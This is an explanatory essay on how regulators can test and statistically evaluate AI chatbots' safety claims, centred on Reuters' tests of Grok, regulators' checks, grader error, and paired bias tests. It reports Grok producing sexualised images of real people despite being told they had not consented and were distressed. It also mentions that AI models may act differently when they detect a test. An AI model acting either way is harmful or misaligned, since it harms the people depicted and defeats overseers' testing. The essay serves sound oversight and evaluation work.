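In early January 2026, X faced international outrage because Grok had mass-produced sexualised pictures of real women, and of some children, without their consent. On January 14 the company announced technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), this limit applied to all users, including those who paid. X also blocked people from generating such images through the Grok account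 and "in Grok in X", but only in places where the images are illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking it to show the people in them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to this. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* on February 3, and The Independent carried a long version of the story, *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*.

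In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they told it that they would use the images to degrade the person. A reporter in London asked for pictures of a male colleague, described him as shy, and added that he had been abused as a child. Grok complied, and it kept producing sexualised images after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

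Reuters ran a second round on January 27 and 28, five days after it first asked X and xAI for comment. This time Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. X and xAI did not answer detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies."

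The test has many features of a good protocol. The reporters repeated it after an interval, compared several products, and used photographs of people taking part. It is strong evidence that Grok readily made such images after X's announcement, because scoring the results differently could not plausibly reduce 45 out of 55 to a rare failure.

The fall from 82% to 67% is much harder to interpret. Reuters could not tell whether the model had changed, the company's policy had changed, or the difference was random, and with so few prompts it could easily be random. xAI also had several reasons to change something between the rounds. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, the European Commission announced an investigation on January 26, and Reuters had been asking questions. An agency that wants a first measurement unaffected by its own inquiry should finish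 testing before it writes to the developer.

Reuters also faced the scoring problem. Over both rounds, Grok failed to produce a sexualised image for 24 of 98 prompts, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the rest, it gave no response, showed a generic error message, or made pictures of different people who looked AI-generated. The refusal rate is therefore 7% if only explicit refusals count, and 24% if any outcome without the requested image counts. The second figure matters more to the person in the photograph, but an error message is weak evidence of a safeguard because it may disappear on the next attempt.

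The choice of photographs may also have affected the result. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a journalist who tested Grok on pictures of himself and got intimate images through the app, the website and the chatbot inside X. Six of the nine Reuters reporters were men. If Grok treated men and women differently, the overall rate would depend on how many of each were in the photographs. An investigator can avoid this problem by submitting matched photographs of men and women and reporting the results separately, as in paired tests for bias.

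### A safeguard on X and none next door

X's restrictions covered the Grok account, which replies to public posts, and its output did change. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that the account generated between December 25 and January 1. Around half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14.

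Unlike the Reuters test, the AI Forensics count measured what users had obtained from Grok, which depends on what they asked for as well as on what Grok refused. After two weeks of public outrage, people may have made fewer such requests. xAI had also limited image creation to paying subscribers by mid-January, and the drop came before X's announcement or on the same day. The sample therefore can't show which measure worked, but it reflects what the public was seeing better than any set of invented prompts would.

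AI Forensics, working with Wired, found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* (Diciu) reports that Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to Grok Imagine, the standalone image tool, and asked for the women to be shown in bikinis. They got short videos of the women undressing, and could post this kind of material on X with no sign of moderation. The New York Times (2026) also found that the restrictions on X did not extend to the app or the website. On X, Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in other revealing outfits.

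An agency would have a better case that X's statement was false in what it implied than in what it literally said. Read literally, its first sentence concerned only "the Grok account", and most of the damaging results came from elsewhere. X did not say whether people could still make such images in the standalone app. But reasonable readers of an announcement about Grok could well assume that it covered Grok wherever they used it.

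The agency would also have to decide whom to pursue. In an August filing with Brazil's electoral authorities, X (2026) listed the version inside X, the grok.com website and the mobile apps as ways to use Grok. It described the developer, by then called SpaceXAI, as a separate company. The company that published the statement may not control all the products readers thought it covered.

### Regulators' own tests

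Brazil's data-protection agency, ANPD (2026), tested Grok itself between January 9 and 16, using the free assistants at grok.com and at another web address with Grok Imagine's name in it. Staff used pictures of a colleague and no images of children, real or synthetic. In an early test without any uploaded photograph, they asked grok.com for explicit nude images of a particular person. Grok generated the images but blurred them and blocked the download. It then refused to remove the blur, on the grounds that it could not make such images of public figures, and also refused a similar request for fictional people.

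A blurred picture is hard to score because the model made the image but the filter kept the user from getting what he asked for. It counts as a success if the claim being tested is "users cannot obtain such images" and as a failure if the claim is "Grok will not generate them." The test dates also matter because X announced its restrictions in the middle of ANPD's eight days, so a record that gave only the month would be nearly useless here. Anyone can put a product's name in a web address, so the investigator should confirm who runs a site before blaming the developer for what it produces.

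ANPD and two other Brazilian authorities then checked the announced fix and concluded on February 11 that X's measures were insufficient, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). They had reason to reject X's assurances because preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still generating sexualised content of children and of adults who had not consented. X had also supplied no evidence or technical documentation showing that its measures worked. ANPD and the consumer secretariat ordered the company to fix all versions of Grok and to document the results within five business days, which made X responsible for proving that the next fix worked.

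The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tested chatbots more systematically. Its *In het kort* (2025) summarises a test of nine apps that offered virtual friendship or mental-health support. The AP examined whether the apps were open and consistent about being AI, how they responded to mental-health problems, and what they did in a crisis. It tested the crisis responses with an indirect remark, an indirectly described action and an explicit statement. Each time, it scored only whether the chatbot referred the user to a source of help, which the apps hardly ever did.

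A yes-or-no question like that is easy to score, and graders will seldom disagree about it. But it misses a lot, because a chatbot could give a helpline number and then say something terrible. The AP published part of a conversation from October 21, 2024, in which a therapist character on a companion app insisted it was a "100% real live person". DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025) adds that the apps' answers were worse in Dutch than in English, so a developer's English test results may say little about the product Dutch customers use.

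Before the national election of October 2025, the AP ran a larger test of voting advice. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked whom the voter should choose. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) puts the share at over 80% for one of the four. The chatbots almost never suggested some smaller parties, even for profiles that matched those parties' views.

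The design is clever because the AP used the same number of profiles for every party, so a chatbot that matched voters well would have put each party first about equally often. The AP also compared the chatbots with two established Dutch voting guides that do not use generative AI, so it could show that the task was feasible. The result still depends on whether the AP's "typical" profiles resembled real voters.

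The AP used the results of its voting test to warn the public, and the test did not check a particular developer's promise. But Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, wanted chatbots to decline requests for voting advice, as he said they already decline requests about improvised weapons. If a developer adopted that policy and advertised it, the AP could reuse its profiles to check the claim.

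Pennsylvania based a lawsuit on a much smaller test. Fortune (2026) reports that an investigator from the state's professional licensing agency opened an account on Character.AI, where users chat with AI characters that other users may have created, and searched for "psychiatry". According to the Shapiro Administration, which announced the lawsuit in May, characters claimed to be licensed medical professionals, and one said it held a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. The state did not need a failure rate because it alleged that the company was practising medicine without a licence, which a few conversations could show. The licensing agency could also check the number itself. An investigator could test a claim like "our characters never pose as doctors" in the same way, because one clear counterexample would disprove it.

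### The case for black-box testing as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every audit of an AI system should include at least black-box access, mainly because the alternatives are weaker. Two models trained on the same data by the same procedure can behave quite differently, so an auditor can't tell from a developer's training records exactly how the finished product will respond to a request. The product's own replies are direct evidence. They compare black-box testing to crashing a car to see what happens, and access to the model's weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

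Testing through the public product also has practical advantages. The same requests can be used on products from different companies, as Reuters showed, and reused after a developer rebuilds its model. The tester doesn't see trade secrets, so the developer has less to object to. She can try situations that haven't yet come up in real use. She may not need technical skill, since she tests the whole product as a customer would use it. The hardest decisions in the Grok and Dutch tests were what to ask and how to judge the answers, and a consumer-protection lawyer is reasonably well equipped to make both.

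An agency does not always need to test a product to bring a case. The FTC built its cases against DoNotPay and Workado on the companies' lack of evidence for their claims. But if an agency wants to learn whether a safeguard works, there is probably no substitute for testing the product, because a developer's own results come from prompts it chose, and documents about its filters describe what the filters are supposed to do.

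An investigator can get an accurate record of 300 conversations and still have a poor picture of what happens to customers. Cen and Alur are therefore too optimistic when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They contrast AI systems with human hiring managers, who can behave differently in front of an auditor.

### How a careful test can still mislead

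Developers change products without telling anyone, and after a change neither side can rerun the original test on the public product. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's filters briefly treated "What is protein?" as a dangerous question, so a test that week would have given a different result from one a few days later. A later fix doesn't make an earlier claim true, but the agency will have to rely on its own records of the old behaviour. It can reduce the problem by completing each round of tests within a few days and by sending the same small set of requests every week to detect sudden changes. Some developers let API customers select a dated version of a model, which makes tests easier to repeat, but the API may lack the app's filters and instructions.

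Evidence found online is especially hard to date. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covers a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexualised images and videos through public Grok links. The site doesn't show when users made them. Some links had appeared on X only days earlier, but an image can be much older than its link. The collection shows that Grok was still hosting the material, but not how much of it Grok generated after the January restrictions.

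Memory creates another difference between the tester and the customer. Many chatbots keep details from past conversations and use them in later ones. A new account has no history, while a teenager may have confided in a chatbot for six months. That history could make the chatbot more careful with her, because it contains signs that she is at risk, or less careful, because the chatbot has adapted to her. The investigator can run the main test on new accounts with memory switched off, so that one request doesn't influence the next, and then repeat part of it on accounts that staff have used normally for some weeks. The second group will be small and less uniform, but more like the accounts of the people the agency wants to protect.

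Long conversations may be the most serious omission. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) notes that several people killed themselves after extended conversations with companion chatbots, and that families have sued, alleging that the chatbots encouraged isolation and, in some cases, supported suicidal plans. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. A test that sends one request per conversation could therefore find an excellent refusal rate in a product that fails the users who depend on it most. Such a test would be a fair check of Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 5, which covers only "single-turn" requests, but its results would not justify telling parents that a chatbot is safe.

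Testing long conversations is slow and harder to standardise because the chatbot's replies differ each time, so the tester can't follow a fixed script for fifty messages. Instead, she can outline the user's situation, when he mentions his distress and what he eventually requests, and have several people act it out. Twenty conversations of an hour each would take half a working week. Twenty conversations are too few to measure a low failure rate, but they may be enough to show whether the refusals weaken at all.

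A product can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing too much. A chatbot that declined every message containing the word "suicide" would score perfectly on the forty prohibited requests, but it would also turn away a girl asking how to help her friend. The protocol includes harmless requests to catch this. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every one of Reuters' prompts, which is clearly better than what Grok did, but those prompts don't test whether the three would also refuse a swimwear shop editing pictures of its own models. Over-refusal matters if the developer also advertises a helpful assistant, as false alarms did in the Evolv case, but it doesn't make the claim "refuses self-harm requests" false.

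Some claims can't be tested directly because a failed safeguard would produce illegal material. An investigator who gets an image generator to make sexual pictures of children may have committed a serious crime, whatever her purpose. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could fall under American laws on AI-generated abusive images. ANPD used only pictures of an adult colleague. AI Forensics looked at images others had already made, and reported those of people who appeared to be minors to French regulators and to an organisation that handles such reports. These limits are sensible but leave the most important safeguard largely unmeasured. A product that makes sexualised images of adults without consent could still block every such image of a child, and the reverse is possible too. An agency checking this safeguard will mostly need the developer's records or a body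 with legal authority to test.

Finally, a product can behave differently when someone tests it. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and other readings to detect an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models can also behave differently when something in a conversation suggests a test.

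Researchers working with West Virginia University exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. An agency can test a chatbot in a similar way by using customer accounts and writing requests that read like a customer's. But the road tests showed only that the emissions were too high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and regulators learned the real cause when the company admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests.

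## How many tests it takes to support or refute a claim

Suppose the investigator sends the fictional teen chatbot 40 prohibited requests, five times each, and it declines all 200 times. Whether 200 refusals are enough to support the developer's claim depends on how rare the developer said failures were. A chatbot that fails once in 500 requests would still have about a two in three chance of declining all 200.

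### What a clean record supports

If a developer claims that its product "fails less than 1% of the time" and the true rate is exactly 1%, the claim is barely false. A randomly chosen reply is then fine with probability 0.99, two in a row with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and n in a row with probability 0.99^n. The probability of 100 fine replies in a row is 37%, so a clean record of 100 is weak evidence for the claim. For 299 replies, the probability drops below 5%. By convention, a clean record of that length supports the claim at 95% confidence, because a product that failed 1% of the time or more would produce it less than one time in twenty.

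For any claimed failure rate p, the record must be long enough to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of clean replies:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when a tester may stop. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is roughly 3/p. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Conversely, after n clean replies, the true rate is probably below 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning to medical researchers that seeing no bad events does not show that the risk is zero. The investigator's 200 clean replies support, at best, a claim that the true rate is below 1.5%.

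Pieces advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. Supporting that claim would take about 300,000 outputs with no severe hallucinations, and at three minutes each, one person would need more than seven years to check them. The agency can instead ask the company how many outputs it checked before advertising and how many had severe hallucinations. If it checked 5,000 and found none, the record supports a rate below about one in 1,700, a limit sixty times higher than the one advertised. With one severe hallucination, the company would have needed to check about 474,000 outputs to support its claim, and with two, about 630,000.

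Rates this low still matter for a popular product. At ten million conversations a day, one failure per 100,000 means a hundred failures daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a product in use often handles orders of magnitude more requests than its developer tested, so failures can first appear after release. As a shortcut, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, concentrate sampling on half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Their method relies on the model's internal activity, so a developer could use it but an investigator with an ordinary account could not.

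### Why one failure can be enough

Refuting the same claim takes far fewer tests. If failures occur less than once per 100,000 outputs, a random sample of 1,000 will contain a failure at most 1% of the time (1 − 0.99999^1000). If an investigator finds one, either the claim is false or the sample was an unlikely one. If the claim is true, two failures would appear in at most about one in 20,000 such samples.

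| Claimed failure rate | Clean random outputs needed to support it at 95% | One failure refutes it at 95% if the whole sample is no larger than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 in 10 | 29 | No sample is small enough |
| Less than 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 51 |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5,129 |

The 1% means that if an agency ran this test on a hundred products that only just met their claims, it would expect to find a failure in about one of them. It is not the probability that the claim is true. The agency can guard against such false alarms by drawing another 1,000 outputs before accusing anyone, which is still far less work than drawing 300,000.

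A claim is harder to refute when the developer admits to a higher failure rate. If a company says its chatbot fails 5% of the time, 200 replies should contain about ten failures, and an investigator would need to find at least 16 for chance to be an implausible explanation.

### Repeating a request adds less than it seems

These calculations assume that the replies are independent, and 200 replies to 40 requests are not. If a request gets past the safeguards once, it will probably do so again. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if repeats of a request are no more alike than replies to different requests, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With m replies per request, the sample is worth only its nominal size divided by the design effect:

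design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Correlation between responses to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses gave about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The published error margins were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow, as the audit acknowledges. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites earlier work in which the correct margins were more than three times as wide as the usual ones.

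With the same ρ, the investigator's 200 replies would count as about 119 independent replies, and her clean record would support "less than 2.5%" instead of "less than 1.5%". She can't estimate ρ from a record without failures, so the developer's critics could insist on counting only the 40 requests, which would support only "less than about 7%". Further repeats would soon add little, because at this ρ, 40 requests can never be worth more than about 234 independent replies, however often she sends them. She would learn more from another hundred conversations if she wrote new requests for them.

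Repeating requests still helps find those that the chatbot usually refuses but sometimes answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests 20 times each to four small open models, varying the random seed and the setting that controls how freely a model varies its wording. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full answer), although most repeats agreed. Labels were most consistent for requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 of these, and least consistent for requests for copyrighted text. Large commercial models may behave differently.

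A report should also make clear whether it counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a system card that reported problems with 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with problems is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the developer had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been from 4 to 20 bad responses. The number of bad responses is what matters to users, because they receive responses.

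### What the Reuters counts establish

When a test finds many failures, the useful summary is a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The textbook version takes the observed rate q and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it works badly for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. With no failures at all, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the tester had become certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which statistical software can compute:

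( q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In its January tests of Grok, Reuters got sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The 95% Wilson intervals for Grok's compliance rate are 69.7% to 89.8% and 52.5% to 79.5%, so both results are consistent with a constant rate of 75%.

A change can be real even when the two intervals overlap, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. The observed rate fell by 14 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 31 points to a rise of about 3, so the counts are consistent with a safeguard that became much better or slightly worse. If nothing had changed at xAI, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

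The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the prompts were not all independent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* shows that some were follow-ups to earlier requests about the same person. A chatbot that has complied once in a conversation may be more likely to comply again. If this clustering halved the effective sample size, the intervals would widen to about 64–92% and 46–83%.

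To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, Reuters would have needed about 140 independent prompts in each round. Sending the same prompts in both rounds could reduce that number, for the same reason that paired tests help in measuring bias. Even at the lowest of these rates, 46%, failures would be common.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A test with thousands of replies usually needs an AI grader, which will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The flagged share q therefore combines real failures and false alarms. If t is the true failure rate, then

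q = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

t = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 100 of 1,000 replies as failures. If it catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of acceptable replies (its specificity), the true failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. The grader caught about 53 of the 59 real failures and wrongly flagged about 47 of the 941 acceptable replies. An agency that published 10% as the failure rate would overstate it by about 70%.

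*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process speech, includes a table of its AI grader's errors. Human reviewers checked 500 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 90.8% of them. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, for a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. If it flagged 20% of the replies in a new test, the estimated share of unsafe replies, corrected for these errors, would be about 7.4%.

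*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy as well as sampling uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the grader has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Even with unlimited test replies, an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 human-labelled examples. An agency could label that many in a few days.

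The correction depends heavily on the two error rates. In the example with 10% flagged, raising the specificity from 95% to 97% increases the corrected rate to 8.0%, while lowering the specificity to 90% reduces the corrected rate to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can go badly wrong when the grader is weak, which brings the denominator close to zero, or when a tester uses error rates measured on another model's output. The labelled examples should therefore come from the product under investigation.

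The correction is not much use for very rare failures. Suppose a grader with 99.9% specificity checks 300,000 outputs from a product that fails once per 100,000. It will flag about 300 acceptable outputs along with the three real failures. Someone has to read all the flagged outputs, which would take a day or two.

### How reliable AI graders are

In recent measurements, automated graders' agreement with human labels ranges from very high to too low to be useful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a grader based on GPT-5.5 with human labels for full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. The grader matched the human labels on 95 of 100 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.857 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). It had detailed instructions and 25 worked examples, and two people had agreed on the human labels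 beforehand.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight AI graders the same 900 responses and the same written rules. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three smallest graders tended to label harmful answers as "evasive". On another set of 900 responses, one of these three found no compliance, yet it agreed with a stronger reference grader on 78% of the labels. A program that labelled every response a refusal would have agreed on about 72%. A lawyer who hears that a grader is "78% accurate" should ask how many of the real failures it caught.

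Choosing a larger grader did not resolve the disagreement, because the remaining graders' compliance rates still differed by a factor of about two to three. The written scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of grader. Changing how borderline categories were counted moved one grader's non-refusal rate from 42% to 59% on identical text.

Graders struggle most with outputs from deliberate attempts to break a safeguard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-checked labels and found that several specialised graders did little better than chance on such outputs. This probably overstates the problem for an ordinary test, because people labelled only outputs that an earlier grader had flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, the easy cases to grade. The graders it tested were also older and smaller than the one Li and colleagues used.

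Agreement between AI and human graders can also vary by language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports kappas of 0.85 to 0.91 between an AI grader of refusals and native speakers of several Indian languages, but only 0.56 for Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so an investigator who reads the disputed replies may find a fixable fault in the prompts.

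Having the same grader rate a reply repeatedly does little to guard against error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by one AI model were as informative as between one and two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. An agency would do better to pay people to check a random sample of the grades, including those for replies that the grader passed.

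### Random samples and requests chosen to provoke

The 3/p formula is valid only for a random sample of whatever the claim covers. If a developer says that fewer than one in 100,000 responses are harmful, the sample has to come from customers' actual conversations, which only the developer has. An investigator's forty requests about self-harm are not a random sample of those conversations, so even ten harmful responses to them would not refute the claim.

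A failure rate can be very small because the developer divided by all messages, not just the dangerous ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks for self-harm instructions and the chatbot complies with a tenth of those requests. If nothing else goes wrong, its failure rate is one in 100,000 messages. The developer could report this figure honestly even though one in ten teenagers who asked for instructions got them. A lawyer who sees a very small failure rate should therefore ask what the developer divided by. If she also learns what share of messages are dangerous, she can convert the overall failure rate into the rate for dangerous messages.

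| Claim | Sample that tests it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses are harmful" | Random draw from customers' conversations | One or two failures in 1,000 |
| "Refuses requests for self-harm instructions" | Random draw from real requests of that kind, or realistic ones written in advance | More failures than a reasonable reader would expect |
| "Our characters never pose as doctors" | Any conversation, including one designed to provoke | One clear counterexample |
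| "Extremely difficult to break" | Skilled people trying to break it, with a record of their time and methods | Several quick successes |

An agency that tests with written requests must also decide whether its result covers only those requests or others like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Repeating the forty requests many times would establish the chatbot's failure rate on those forty almost exactly, but the uncertainty about other teenagers' messages would remain. Consumers care about the wider population of messages, so the agency should normally report the interval for that population. Even this interval may be too narrow, because, as Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation,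 and Benchmarking*, the usual intervals leave out variation from the phrasing of prompts, the model's settings and the choice of grader. Messing argues that this variation can be enough to reverse a conclusion.

Tests designed to provoke failure are right for claims about resistance to attack. A clean record on these tests is harder to interpret, though, because an attacker can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous and fails all ten tests of each step. Under the paper's assumptions, this record supports the claim that the risk is at most 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the 1% limit over only 10 attempts.

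### Results chosen afterwards

Suppose a developer's model fails 1% of the time, and the developer wants a run of 299 replies with no failures to support a claim of "less than 1%". A single run has about a 5% chance of having no failures. If the developer makes ten runs and publishes the best, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 40%. An agency couldn't tell from the published run alone that there were nine others.

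Investigators can make the same mistake. If an agency tests twenty subjects, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and reports only the worst, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent violation in a product with nothing wrong. Stopping as soon as the count looks bad also makes a false alarm more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a tester who chooses the number of tests or the passing rule after seeing the responses must separately calculate how often that procedure gives a wrong result. It is simpler to keep to the original test plan, including the number of replies. An investigator who notices something unexpected can write a new plan and test it on fresh conversations.

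### What a court is likely to ask

Courts seem to have rarely examined statistical tests of a chatbot's refusals so far, but the general rules for expert evidence suggest what they will look for. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges may consider whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed and accepted it, what standards control its use, and its known or potential error rate. For an AI grader, the error rate means its sensitivity and specificity on the tested product's replies. Some state courts put more weight on general acceptance, which could favour a plain Wilson interval over a newer technique.

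The 95% convention is not a legal threshold. In a civil case, an agency usually has to show that its allegation is more likely true than not, and it can combine a test with complaints, internal emails and testimony. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities case, the Supreme Court did not require statistical significance to show that reports of a cold remedy destroying people's sense of smell mattered to investors. An agency could therefore use a count that falls short of 95% confidence, though the developer's expert will point out the shortfall.

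That expert will probably spend more time on how the agency chose its requests than on its formulas. She will ask who wrote the requests, whether anyone tested them beforehand, how many conversations the agency discarded, and whether its grader gives the same results on a second run. She will also want every transcript so she can grade them herself.

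## Checking claims about bias

A reply that contains self-harm instructions is a failure whoever receives it, but if a hiring assistant rejects an applicant called Lakisha, an investigator can't tell from her application alone whether her name affected the decision. To check a claim such as "our model treats every group fairly", the investigator has to decide which comparison between groups would test the claim, then compare the results.

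### Pairs that differ only in a name

Civil-rights enforcers developed the paired test to detect bias long before chatbots existed. In a paired housing test, two people with matching incomes and references, one white and one Black, ask about the same apartment and write down what the agent tells them. In 1977 the US housing department paid for more than 3,000 such tests in 40 metropolitan areas. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a company that had falsely told her it had no vacancies, even though she never intended to rent.

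In hiring, testers can send a pair of résumés instead of a pair of people. For a 2004 paper, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, to which they had randomly assigned names. Résumés with names common among white Americans received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with names common among Black Americans.

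Paired testing works better on a language model than on landlords or employers. Two human testers never match perfectly, and an employer who receives the same résumé twice may get suspicious. An investigator can give a chatbot the same application under two names, in separate conversations with memory switched off, so the first doesn't affect the second. The investigator should use dozens of names for each group, because any single name also suggests age, class or religion.

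Suppose she submits 500 pairs of applications to a hiring assistant and asks each time whether to invite the applicant for interview.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Invites both | 160 |
| Invites only the applicant with a group A name | 40 |
| Invites only the applicant with a group B name | 20 |
| Invites neither | 280 |

The 440 pairs with matching results don't show which group the assistant prefers. If the name made no difference, the other 60 would split like coin tosses, about 30 each way. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

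(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400/60 ≈ 6.7

Group A gets an extra invitation in 4% of pairs, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 7%. Chance alone would produce a figure this large about one time in a hundred (p ≈ 0.01), so the preference is probably real, though not huge.

Pairing the applications makes a big difference to the strength of this evidence. The assistant invited 40% of group A and 36% of group B. If the investigator had instead sent 1,000 unrelated applications, 500 from each group, and found the same rates, the usual comparison would give a p-value of about 0.19, and the developer's expert would attribute the gap to chance.

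Some of the 60 split pairs come from the model's randomness. That noise favours neither group, so it won't create a false preference, but it can hide a real one. She can measure the noise by sending a hundred of the applications twice under the same name. If she built her 500 pairs from only 50 résumés, they provide less evidence than 500 independent pairs would, for the same reason that repeated requests do.

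No test of this kind can support a claim of zero bias. Even if the assistant had no preference and 12% of pairs split by chance, she would need about 4,600 pairs to narrow the interval to one percentage point either way. A comparative claim has the same problem. To check Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Opus 4.8 on bias, she would have to decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as comparable. A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

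### Which way language models lean

Published tests have found bias in different directions. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington ranked more than 500 résumés against job descriptions, using open models that match documents to queries. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%.

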